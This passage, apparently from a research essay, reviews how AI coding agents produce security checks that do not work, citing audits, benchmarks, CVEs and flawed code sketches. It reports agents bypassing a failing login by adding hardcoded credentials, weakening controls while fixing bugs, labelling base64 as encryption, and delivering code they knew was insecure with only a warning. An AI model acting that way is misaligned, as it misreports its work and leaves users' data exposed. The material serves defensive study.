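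The treatment of SQL injection is less convincing. Some of the programs used parameterized queries, and the researchers object that these programs had no further defence, such as checking that a numeric input is a number. That check isn't needed to prevent SQL injection, because a parameterized query already keeps the value out of the command. Validation is still useful for other purposes, such as rejecting a negative order quantity. If GPT-4o counted parameterized queries among its 51 cases of SQL injection, the total is too high. That may have happened, since CodeQL, which has rules for SQL injection, found none in the same code. But CodeQL may also have missed real cases, because a short function often doesn't show where its input comes from.

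Newer models still write code that is vulnerable to path traversal. In the exploit tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, at least half of the working solutions to the path tasks were insecure for each of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But many of these failures appear to involve missing protection rather than ineffective checks. In a task on unpacking archives, for instance, programs in C and C++ reproduced an example from the prompt that had no path check.

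### How often human-written sanitizers fail

People also write bad sanitizers, and Klein and colleagues measured how often. In April and May 2021 they crawled the 20,000 most popular websites with a modified Firefox that recorded every operation on text taken from the web address. On 3,787 sites such text reached a place where it could run as code, and on 1,415 of those at least some of it passed through a sanitizer first. They found 817 distinct sanitizers and could analyse 705. For each of these, they computed the set of all strings it could return and checked whether any would work as an attack where the site used the output.

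Klein and colleagues judged 88 of the 705 sanitizers insecure, or 12.5%. They could retest 78 of these on the live sites and got code to run past 40, so the confirmed failure rate is nearer 6%. In many of the other cases, the page removed the attack text in a separate step. Even 6% may be too high for modern browsers, which automatically encode web addresses. The researchers switched that encoding off because older browsers lack it and because they wanted to study deliberate protection.

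The study found no sanitizer on 2,372 of the 3,787 sites and an insecure one on 102.

These results do not show that people write better sanitizers than models do. The sample consists of popular sites whose code had been in use for some time, and covers one kind of attack in one language. The figures for generated code come from tasks that researchers chose because mistakes were likely, and are mostly counts of programs rather than sanitizers. A fair comparison would require extracting the sanitizers from generated applications and analyzing them in the same way.

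Klein and colleagues also checked whether the sanitizers would work elsewhere. Of the 480 that protected an HTML attribute, only 18% handled every character on OWASP's list for that context. Most of the rest were adequate where they were used, but a small edit to the surrounding code, such as a switch from double to single quotes, could make them useless. They could also fail if a programmer or an agentic coding tool found a function called `sanitize` and reused it on another page.

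## Login, permission and encryption code that restricts nothing

The grammar of HTML settles which characters a sanitizer has to deal with, and it is the same for every website. Nothing comparable settles who may read an invoice. The owner of an application decides that, often without writing it down, and the code seldom records the decision. Take a check for whether the visitor has logged in:

```python
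if not user.is_authenticated:
    abort(401)
```

These two lines are enough on a forum where anyone may open an account and read everything, but on a payroll site they let every employee read every salary. Applying the working definition to an access check therefore requires specifying who is acting as well as what they do, as in "a customer reads another customer's invoice". Whether that counts as an attack depends on whether the site's owner meant to allow it.

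A login that works correctly still protects nothing if anyone can register. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes a Wired report that some applications built with Lovable, Replit and similar tools only required visitors to sign in with an email address, and accepted any address. Base44, another of these tools, had a related weakness in the platform itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security firm Wiz had found two unrestricted registration endpoints that let outsiders create accounts on applications that were supposed to be private. It is not known whether AI wrote that part of Base44.

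### Login checks with a gap

The best-documented examples in generated code come from Deng and colleagues, who audited vibe-coded applications that were live on the internet. One is the application whose `validateApiKey` check leaves 11 older handlers open. Two lines are enough to show the problem:

```javascript
app.use("/api/v1", validateApiKey, v1Router);
app.post("/whisper-transcribe", handler);
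```

The program checks for a key only on addresses that begin with `/api/v1`. The check sits right above the older routes, so someone who searches the file for it could easily assume that it covers the whole server. A request to the second address goes straight to its handler, which, judging by its name, transcribes recordings, probably at the owner's expense. Nothing visibly breaks, because the older features work as before. Extending the check to them would have been more disruptive, since any page that called an old address without a key would have stopped working.

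In another application the sign-in route was unfinished. This is a shortened version with some names changed:

```javascript
app.post("/signin", async (req, res) => {
  const { email, password } = req.body;
  const account = await findByEmail(email);
  // TODO: check the password once the database stores one
  startSession(req, account.id);
});
```

The handler reads the password from the request in its second line and never uses it again. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can log in as that customer. Honest users don't notice, because entering their own address and password takes them to their own account. An unregistered address probably still fails, since there is no account to open, so the page appears to turn some people away. One attempt with a wrong password would expose the fault. According to the original comment, the users table had no password field yet, so the program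 had no way to check the passwords it collected.

In a third case, the application's login service, Supabase, was returning an authentication error. The agent made the error go away by adding a second login route with credentials written into the code. The original login may have been sound, but the applications in this study were open source, so anyone who read the repository could find the credentials for the second route.

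### Encryption that leaves the secret readable

The `encrypt` function that returns base64 was part of a larger routine named `securelyStoreTokens`. The routine took a token that gives access to a user's account and saved it in localStorage, browser storage that any script on the page can read. Someone reading the code sees two names that describe protection and a comment that calls the encoding suitable for a demo, while the user notices nothing wrong.

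Replacing base64 with a real cipher would help less here than it would for a stolen database, because the page's own script needs the key to use the token, and an attacker's script running on the same page could use that key too. Keeping the token on the server avoids this problem.

The API key encrypted with a Caesar cipher has the same weakness. The code stores the scrambled key in a field called `encryptedOpenAIKey`, and the comment above it gives the size of the shift. When the program runs, it reverses the shift and calls OpenAI's service, so every feature that depends on the key works. The first symptom may well be a bill for somebody else's usage. The agent followed the project's instruction file, so a reviewer comparing the code with its specification would find no fault. Even a stronger cipher would not have made the key safe to publish if the program had to contain the means of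 decrypting it.

Wiz describes the usual fix in its guide to common faults in vibe-coded applications. The key stays on a server, which receives the browser's request and calls the outside service. The browser never receives the key, so the code running there has no key to encrypt.

### Failing open

Deng and colleagues also found a program that stored secrets and called `crypto.createCipherGCM` to encrypt them. Node.js, the system that runs the program, has no such function, so the call failed every time, and the error handling around it let the program continue without effective encryption. The name is convincing because GCM is a respected way of using a cipher and Node.js has encryption functions with similar names. To notice the mistake, a reviewer would have to know the library well or look the name up.

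The following sketch is not that application's code, but it shows how this can happen:

```javascript
function protect(secret) {
  try {
    return crypto.createCipherGCM(secret, key);
  } catch (err) {
    console.warn("encryption failed");
    return secret;
  }
}
```

Calling the missing function raises an *exception*, a signal that interrupts the program and passes control to any code written to handle the problem. The `catch` block writes a line to a log and returns the secret unchanged. The program then saves the secret as though it were encrypted. JavaScript checks that a function exists only when the program calls it, so the application starts normally. In a language such as Rust, the program would not have compiled.

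Deng and colleagues observe that when a model invents a technical detail, many of the resulting mistakes break a feature and so disappear during development. Only those that fail unnoticed remain in finished applications, and Deng and colleagues found just 13 vulnerabilities of this type. Error handling like that in the sketch makes such a mistake more likely to survive, because it removes the crash that would have revealed it.

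Permission checks can fail open in the same three steps:

```python
def may_view(user, invoice):
    try:
        return permissions.allows(user, invoice)
    except Exception:
        return True
```

Suppose the server that stores permissions stops responding. The call to `allows` raises an exception, the `except` line catches it, and the function returns `True`, so the program shows the invoice to whoever requested it. When the server is working, the function gives correct answers and passes any test that compares them with the permissions on record. Returning `True` lets customers keep working during an outage, which may be why somebody wrote it this way. If the last line returned `False`, an outage would lock everyone out, but people would report the problem within minutes and no invoice would leak.

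In the two sketches, the encryption call never works, while the permission check works until something breaks. An attacker who can overload the permissions server can choose when that happens.

A missing setting, like an exception, can disable a security check. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, can take instructions through chat services such as Feishu, a workplace messaging app. Feishu can sign its messages so that the recipient can verify where they came from. The advisory reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that if the owner had not configured the key for this, the validation code treated the missing key as valid. Strangers who could reach the agent's address might then get messages through to the code that carries out commands. The owner would see nothing unusual, because genuine messages still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-44109* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database,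 rates the fault's severity 9.2 out of 10. The repaired version will not start the Feishu connection without a key.

In an earlier advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27294*, the developers had announced that version 2026.3.12 failed closed unless the owner had set the key. But the later advisory covers every version before 2026.4.15. Either the first repair missed a path or a later change undid it, and the advisories don't show which. GitLab's *GHSA-5mx2-2mgw-x8rm* (2026) records a similar fault in OpenClaw's iMessage plugin, which fell back to accepting messages without a password.

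OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told a podcast that he had "prompted" the prototype into existence, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI agents* describes a team of about three people whose agents review changes, look for security holes and write fixes. A model could plausibly have written these checks, but no published record shows who did.

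Anyone counting cases of failing open under CWE-636, the class for that fault, would miss the Feishu case, because OSV files it under CWE-1188, the class for insecure defaults.

### Checks made only in the browser

A web application runs partly on a server, which its owner controls, and partly in the browser, which the visitor controls. A login check in the browser therefore runs on the attacker's own machine. Wiz found applications that handled the whole login there, in code much like this:

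```javascript
function login(typed) {
  if (typed !== "example-password") return false;
  localStorage.setItem("session", "authenticated");
  return true;
}
```

The password is in the code that every visitor downloads, so anyone can read it. Visitors may not even need the password, because the application records a successful login by saving a fixed word in the browser's storage, which they can edit.

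This fault is harder to notice than the unfinished sign-in route. The page accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one, so even a tester who deliberately mistypes the password will conclude that the login works. Only someone who reads the code or requests the data from the server without using the page will notice the mistake.

Browser checks can make a page more convenient to use, but the server has to provide the protection. For example, a page can hide the "delete" button from people who aren't administrators to spare them a pointless click, as long as the server also refuses the deletion. If confidential text is already in the files that make up the page, the server has sent it before the visitor types anything, so no login on the page can protect it.

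It is unclear how much generated code has this fault. Deng and colleagues found 79 authentication failures in browser code and 85 in server code, but the browser figure includes mistakes other than those in login checks. Wiz, which sells security scanning, gives two anonymized examples but no count. It also reports working with Lovable to change the standing instructions of Lovable's model so that the model treats secrets in browser code as a risk.

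### Database policies that are switched on and too permissive

Applications made with Lovable usually keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service, and the visitor's browser sends queries to the database directly. The browser identifies the application with a key that is public by design. Nearly all the protection therefore depends on *row-level security*, a set of rules inside the database that decide which rows each requester may read or change. A rule might look like this:

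```sql
create policy "Customers can view invoices"
  on invoices for select using (true);
```

The database evaluates the condition in the last pair of brackets for each row. Here the condition is `true`, so every visitor can read every invoice. The same rule would be correct for a shop's product table, but invoices need a condition that compares the row's owner with the user making the request, such as `auth.uid() = customer_id`.

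A policy whose condition is `true` places no limit on the queries visitors send to the database themselves. The flaw is easy to miss in the code because row-level security is on and the policy has a sensible name. It doesn't show on the page either, where each customer sees only their own invoices because the page requests only those. The rule may be written this way because, when row-level security is on and a table has no policy, the database returns no rows and the page looks empty. Setting the condition to `true` is the quickest way to fill it.

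The best-known case is in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in actual products. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) describes an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable up to 15 April 2025, which let people who had not logged in read or write arbitrary database tables on the sites Lovable generated. The record classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization (CWE-863). *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

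Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, discovered the fault in March 2025 on Linkable, a site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He and a colleague then scanned the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules on 170 of them, about 10% (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). That figure combines sites that had no rules with sites whose rules were wrong. It may be too low, because the scan covered only home pages. It may also include tables that were meant to be public, since Palmer doesn't explain how the scan distinguished them from private ones, but the exposed data did include payment details and secret keys.

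Linkable had both kinds of fault. In March its user table had no working rules. When Palmer tested the site again in May, the rules appeared to restrict visitors who had logged in, but anonymous visitors could still read everything and create a record marked as paid. A customer who logged in to test the site would have found the rules working. In *CVE-2025-48757*, his formal description of the vulnerability, Palmer (2025) writes of policies that "don't match the business logic". The database correctly enforced rules that did not express what the owner wanted, which is the general difficulty with access checks.

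Lovable disputes the record, and NIST's entry includes its position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. That argument concerns who is to blame and does not change the technical finding. Lovable's public statements also weakened the argument. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the company telling users in April that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while recommending a human security review for sensitive data. After the disclosure, Lovable conceded that it was "not yet where we want to be" on security.

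On 24 April 2025, Lovable introduced a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a table had any policy. A policy of `true`, which restricts nothing, would have passed, and an owner with no security training would have had good reason to believe the data was protected.

Alex Stamos, then head of security at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that it is safer not to let visitors query the database directly. The application's server can instead check what each person may see and fetch only that. The check still has to be correct, but visitors can't get around it by writing a different query.

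Access rules can also be reversed. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an application hosted on Lovable that exposed 18,697 user records, according to The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026). SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that one of the application's access functions blocked logged-in users and admitted logged-out ones. This should have been noticeable, but perhaps ordinary use of the site rarely called the function. Lovable's security chief replied that the company offers a free scan before publication, that acting on the results is up to the user, and that the application included code Lovable had not generated. It is therefore uncertain whether a model wrote the reversed check.

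### A check that expert reviewers missed

In most of these cases, it is doubtful that anyone with security training read the code before release. But Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, says in the description of its workers-oauth-provider library that security experts reviewed every line against the relevant standards. The library "was largely written with the help of Claude", Anthropic's model, but Cloudflare rejects the label "vibe coded".

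The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to an account at another service without handing over the password. The service first gives the application a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code might try to exchange it first. An extension called PKCE guards against this by having the application create a secret at the start and send the service a value derived from it. The application must present the secret when it exchanges the code, and the service checks it against that value, so a thief who has only the code can't get a token.

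OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025) confirms that the library implemented PKCE but that an attacker could make it skip the check, which "completely bypasses PKCE protection". Legitimate applications completed the check as intended, so their logins gave no sign of the problem. By the working definition, the check was ineffective against an attacker with a stolen authorization code. It was not the library's only defence, and the advisory rates the fault as medium severity (5.3 out of 10). Cloudflare fixed it in version 0.0.5.

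The advisory does not identify who wrote the faulty lines, and Cloudflare's engineers also edited the code, mostly by prompting Claude again. The case is therefore evidence about a largely AI-written library and its review, but only weak evidence about what Claude writes by itself.

On the same day, a second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), reported that the library never checked whether the application had registered the address where it sent users after login. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, the engineer responsible had known that the library needed this check but forgot to make sure it was there. The same expert review had therefore missed both the absence of this check and the flaw that let an attacker switch off another.

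## How often studies find it in generated code

Most large studies of generated code count vulnerabilities, or programs with at least one, and seldom record whether a protective call was present. Their totals therefore don't distinguish ineffective checks from missing ones. Cloudflare's two advisories, for example, would add two to most counts, although one concerned a check that an attacker could switch off and the other a missing check.

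Suppose a study examines 100 programs, of which 90 have no access check and 10 have a check that does nothing. All of the programs are vulnerable, 10% of them contain an ineffective check, and 100% of the checks that the model wrote are ineffective. Someone who knows only that every program is vulnerable can't work out the other two figures. To measure the share of checks that are ineffective, researchers would have to find every protective call, decide which attack it should stop, and test whether it does. Klein and colleagues did roughly this for sanitizers on popular websites. The studies below report rates per application, task or run rather than per check.

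### The audit of 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues conducted the largest audit of finished applications. They began with 74,800 GitHub repositories that carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable. Filtering by size, documentation and purpose left 38,078, and requiring that AI had written at least 90% of the code left 9,041. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers drew 200 of the live applications at random.

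Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. Together, the audits produced 11,150 findings, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates and dropping flaws that a person had introduced left 2,125 candidates.

A validation agent then read the code for each candidate, traced whether a visitor's input could reach the dangerous operation, looked for sanitizers or guards on the way, and tried a harmless probe against the live site. It passed 1,287 candidates. Two of the authors independently reviewed each one and kept it only if both judged it exploitable, which removed about 8% and left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (a measure that discounts agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect).

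Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the repositories, without seeing the audit reports, to look for anything the audits had missed. They found nothing new, but a sample this small supports only the conclusion that the miss rate is below 15%. The same process found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable application.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and those 182 had a median of six. The researchers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications, followed by injection with 199 and authentication failures with 176. Applications of more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities and those of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1, but the smaller applications had nearly four times as many per line.

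The 91% applies to open-source web applications built with Claude Code or Lovable. It may not hold for private code or other tools, although Deng and colleagues found similar patterns when they analysed the two tools' projects separately. Claude Code also audited applications it had written itself, which is one reason the researchers added a second auditor and human reviewers.

The validation agent looked for guards on each path before it probed the site, which provided nearly all the information needed to count ineffective protections. But the researchers sorted the 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities by how the mistake came about and did not record whether each one had a guard that failed or no guard at all.

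### The eight failure modes

For each vulnerability, two authors read the code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and each labelled how the flaw had arisen. Their initial labels agreed well (kappa 0.82), and they merged the labels into eight failure modes. The last column of this table classifies the modes by whether protection was missing or ineffective, based on the descriptions and examples that Deng and colleagues give.

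| Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | What went wrong | Missing or ineffective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | The code breaks a rule that the user never stated | Either |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | The design aims at a working demo | Either, including dummy encryption |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | A protection reaches only part of the program | Mostly missing on the other paths |
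| Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | A repair weakens or bypasses a control | Either |
| User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | The agent leaves a necessary step to the user | Mostly missing |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | Temporary code goes live | Either |
| Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | The code relies on an invented technical detail | Mostly ineffective |
| Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | The specification asks for something unsafe | Either |

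More than half of the vulnerabilities are in the first row, which is also the hardest to interpret. The unstated rules include hashing passwords, validating input and making security checks on the server. An application that checks logins only in the browser and one that doesn't check them at all both break the last rule, so both would fall in this row. The researchers' example is a missing protection, in which a program wrote an outside service's response into a web page without escaping it.

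Hallucination is the category closest to ineffective protection. Deng and colleagues describe these as cases in which the application keeps running but the intended security mechanism has no effect. Its 1.1% share leaves out ineffective protections counted in other rows. The base64 `encrypt` function counts as demo-oriented design, the Caesar cipher as an insecure instruction, and the sign-in route that ignores the password as a forgotten obligation. No row or sum of rows gives the total share of ineffective protections. Thirteen cases is probably a safe minimum, but the published counts set no useful maximum.

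### Repeating 70 of the mistakes

Deng and colleagues also tested whether an agent given the same task would make the same mistake. They picked 70 vulnerabilities from seven of the failure modes, leaving out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. For each, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning the security requirement, and examined the result by hand.

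They ran every task three times in each of eight configurations, for 1,680 runs in total. The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, with a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. The other configurations changed one thing each:

| Change from the baseline | Flaw returned, out of 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
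| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Standing security instructions for the agent | 25 | 11.9% |

Overall, the flaw came back in 434 runs, or 25.8%. This figure doesn't measure how often agents write vulnerable code, because every task in the set had already produced a vulnerability once, which pushes it up. The researchers also looked only for the original flaw or a similar one, so a run that introduced a quite different flaw counted as clean, which pushes it down.

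The rate fell by almost 14 percentage points from the weakest model to the middle one and then stayed level. The two stronger models, Terra and Sol, differed by a single run, although Deng and colleagues describe the gains as reversing at the top.

Changing the prompt affected the rate more than switching from Terra to Sol. Saying that the code should be ready for production cut the rate by more than half, about as much as installing a set of security instructions. Asking for good structure or a self-review made little difference. The detailed prompt raised the rate the most, by 20 points. The researchers concluded from the agents' records that detailed instructions led the agent to follow the specification literally and rely less on its own judgment about security. A detailed description of the original feature may also steer the agent toward the original design, including its flaw.

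Repairs that weaken a control were the most repeatable mistake, recurring in 13 of 27 baseline runs. Demo-oriented flaws, the group that includes dummy encryption, recurred in 13 of 42, and the production prompt reduced that to 5. Some comparisons rest on very few runs. For example, the rise in insecure instructions under the production prompt, from 8.3% to 25.0%, is a change from one run to three out of 12.

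Identical runs often produced different results. In 123 of the 560 combinations of task and configuration, the three attempts included both secure and insecure code, so one secure run is weak evidence that the same agent's next run will be secure.

### Recognizing a risk without fixing it

Deng and colleagues read the agent's trace, the record of what it wrote and did, for the 434 runs in which the flaw returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix.

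The other 344 traces contained no such acknowledgement, but the results for hidden security rules suggest that the agent often knew the rule anyway. Flaws that violated these rules returned in 16 of 66 runs with the baseline prompt and in 4 of 66 with the production prompt. The phrase "ready for production" contains no information about security, so the agent must already have known how to avoid most of these flaws. It seems to have treated security as part of the job only when the prompt implied that the code would have real users.

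The 90 cases do not show how often agents that recognize a risk go on to fix it, because the researchers looked for acknowledgements only in the failed runs. If agents noticed the risk in 1,000 runs and failed to act in 90, they usually fixed it, but if they noticed it in only 100, they rarely did. Checking the traces of the 1,246 runs without the flaw for acknowledgements would make it possible to calculate the rate.

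In some of the 90 runs, the agent may have omitted the protection and only left a warning about it, since a warning is not itself a protective call. In others, it may have written a placeholder with a protective name and labeled it as a placeholder in a comment, as in the token-storage routine that used base64. Deng and colleagues recommend requiring an agent to stop when it has identified an unresolved risk, so that it can't finish the task by leaving a comment.

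### Benchmarks that attack the code

In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 28 scenarios become 392 tasks across frameworks in six programming languages. According to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the evaluator builds each program, launches it in an isolated environment and sends it real requests that exercise its database and files. The evaluator runs the functional tests first, then the exploits. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes all the functional tests and no exploit succeeds.

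*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, from October 2026, reports some of the newest results. In one run with no security reminder, 26 of 28 programs worked, and 17 of those 26 withstood every exploit. When an agent wrote the programs, 16 of 23 working programs withstood every exploit in one framework and 18 of 24 did in another. Between a quarter and just over a third of the working programs were thus vulnerable to at least one exploit. The samples are small, so a single program changes the rate by about four percentage points.

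Smaller open models do much worse. In *SecPI*, four models with 14 to 70 billion parameters produced working, secure programs on roughly 7% to 18% of tasks. A program that crashes and one that an attacker can break into count equally as failures, so these figures aren't comparable with 17 out of 26.

BaxBench probably misses some flaws and sometimes raises false alarms. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) had a language model write new tests and exploits for the same 28 scenarios, and the new exploits flagged more programs as insecure than the original ones written by experts. A manual check of all 71 new security tests found them good on the whole, but it also found a common false alarm in both sets. Exploits that exhaust a program's memory or storage often penalize it for not handling volumes of data that nobody had specified.

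SusVibes and SecureVibeBench instead test agents on adding to established codebases, which often means editing several files. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes as 186 Python tasks covering 76 types of weakness, compared with 13 in BaxBench. Each task has functional tests and security tests. SecureVibeBench, by Junkai Chen and colleagues, uses scenarios based on realistic vulnerabilities.

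On real projects, AI agents can produce working code far more often than secure code. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a public leaderboard run by a security company, covers 21 combinations of agent and model. In the results dated April 2026, the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 had the best security score. It produced working solutions for 84.9% of the tasks but secure ones for only 24.0%. Another version of the table from Endor Labs gives 87.2% and 23.5% for the same pair, so small differences between agents mean little.

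These scores don't separate missing defences from broken ones. Wang and colleagues also examined what the agents had tried to do, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both had produced working code. In each agent's record, they marked where it planned for a security problem, wrote a control or tested one, and whether that effort addressed the flaw. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively. Sometimes it made a generic attempt at security that did not address the vulnerability.

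Not all of those generic attempts would meet the working definition of ineffective protection, though they resemble it. If an agent adds a length limit to a text field but leaves the field open to SQL injection, the length limit is sound and the protection against injection is missing. A control that addresses the right flaw but fails to prevent it fits the definition more closely.

Wang and colleagues report indirect evidence of ineffective controls in generated code. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, writing a control aimed at the right flaw correlated at 0.469 with passing the security tests, where 1 would mean that the two always went together. Some solutions must therefore have contained a relevant control and failed, or passed without one. The first group would consist largely of ineffective or partial protections. The correlation doesn't show how many solutions fell into each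 group, and those counts would be the nearest thing yet to a rate of ineffective controls in generated code.

### Veracode's scanner results

The most widely quoted pass rates come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. In the test described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment that says what the function should do, with no security guidance. The 80 tasks include five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptographic algorithms, and log injection, in which an attacker's text forges entries in a program's log. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool and does not test it with attacks.

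The average pass rate was 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July. On 29 October a press release by Veracode (2026) announced a rise to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives the breakdown by flaw for that update:

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
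|---|---|---|---|
| Reported average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Plain average of the four flaws | 49% | 49% | 50% |

The last row is calculated from the four above it. Vonk noticed that the October breakdown averages about 50%, well below the reported 62%, and suggested that Veracode might weight the flaws differently. But the spring test had the same number of tasks for every flaw, so weighting can't explain the gap if the design is unchanged. The same mismatch appears in the spring and July figures. Perhaps the breakdowns cover more models than the headline figure does, including older ones. The average of the four flaw rates rose by about one point between July and October, while the headline figure rose by six.

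The set of models also changed, from 11 in July to 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from the addition of stronger models, as Vonk points out. The record is also a smaller improvement than the press release suggests. The release gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) repeats that number. The gain over 72% is one percentage point, which is less than one task in 80.

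Models made some progress on cross-site scripting. Vonk reports that Veracode credits pattern recognition, since choosing a browser function that treats input as plain text prevents most such flaws. Avoiding log injection is harder because the model has to follow a visitor's input to where the program writes it to the log. Vonk quotes no comparable gain for log injection, where the rate has stayed around 12% since the series began.

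Because the test is static, an ineffective protection can count as a success. The 87% for cryptography, for example, could include functions like `encrypt`.

Vonk found a possible case on a website built with Claude Code. The site's search page inserts results as markup in one place, where, according to a comment, the search library has already escaped the text. The code is safe if the library does this, but if a later version stops, the comment will describe a protection that no longer exists. Vonk doubts that any of Veracode's tests would catch this kind of assumption.

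Veracode's commercial interest affects the advice it gives alongside its numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner is better than a top model without one.

### Whether models inherit the fault from people

People wrote ineffective checks long before language models did, and models learned to program from their code. Veracode makes this argument about insecure code in general, saying that public repositories contain a lot of old and insecure code and that models tend to reproduce the patterns they have seen most often. The Java results seem to fit this explanation. Models passed 29% of the Java tasks in spring 2026, compared with 57% to 62% in the other three languages, and Veracode suspects that they learned from millions of lines of Java that predate modern security practice.

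Other evidence extends the argument to protective code. The CWE has separate entries for incorrect authorization and incomplete input filters, and its examples are ordinary programming mistakes. Klein and colleagues found insecure sanitizers on popular websites in 2021, before AI tools wrote much code. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that conventional teams also forget plans and write temporary code, but say that requirement checks, code review and release gates catch many of the resulting mistakes. On this view, models make the same mistakes that programmers always have, but vibe coding removes the people who used to notice them.

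One of Veracode's own results weakens the argument that models write insecure code because they copy common patterns from their training data. Its main example is the SQL query assembled from pieces of text, which it says is far more common in public code than the safe, parameterized kind. Yet models passed 82% of the SQL injection tasks in the same update. If they wrote what they had seen most often, SQL injection should be among their worst results. Later training, or the many tutorials that warn against this mistake, may have outweighed how common the insecure pattern is. The explanation for Java is also only a hypothesis, since Veracode did not train a model on newer Java code to see whether the pass rate rose.

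A few faults look more typical of models. A programmer who calls an encryption function that doesn't exist will usually see the error when they run the code, whereas an agent can write both the call and the error handling that hides its failure. But Deng and colleagues traced only 13 vulnerabilities to invented details. The replay experiment suggests another difference, since a person who knows a security rule is less likely to need the words "ready for production" before applying it. This is a guess, because no human programmers did the 70 tasks.

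Testing whether models inherit these flaws from human code would require people and models to do the same work under the same conditions. The audit of 200 applications has no human-written control group. Deng and colleagues report broken access control in 64% of their applications, compared with 3.74% of OWASP's. They warn that the comparison is for reference only, because the two datasets differ in scope and in how flaws were detected. A fairer control would put human-written applications of similar size and age through the same four audits and the same human review.

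The experiments by Perry, Jost, Mousavi and their colleagues compared programmers with and without AI help, but they graded whole solutions. To find out whether models write more ineffective protections than people do, researchers would also have to count and test the protective calls in each group's code. A model might write so many more checks than a person that it leaves more useless ones in total, even if a smaller share of its checks fail.

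The claim that AI-generated code introduces 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human-written code is not usable evidence that models are worse than people until someone identifies the human-written code used in the comparison. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the figure to Veracode's 2025 report. Veracode says it has used a consistent test since that report, and the test it describes includes no human-written code. The paper also cites Veracode for a finding that about 45% of solutions that pass all their functional tests have severe flaws such as command injection, but the test Veracode describes does not include functional tests, and command injection is not one of the four flaws it covers.

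## What changes when the model is asked for secure code

In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, telling the agent that the code should be ready for production, or giving it standing security instructions, cut the return of known flaws by more than half. Wording therefore matters, but the result doesn't show what the agent writes when someone asks for security. Such a request could produce protection that works, or code that only looks protective, since familiar names and checks are the easiest part of secure code to imitate.

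Suppose someone asks for a secure login page, and the model limits password guessing like this in Flask:

```python
if session.get("failures", 0) >= 5:
    abort(429)
```

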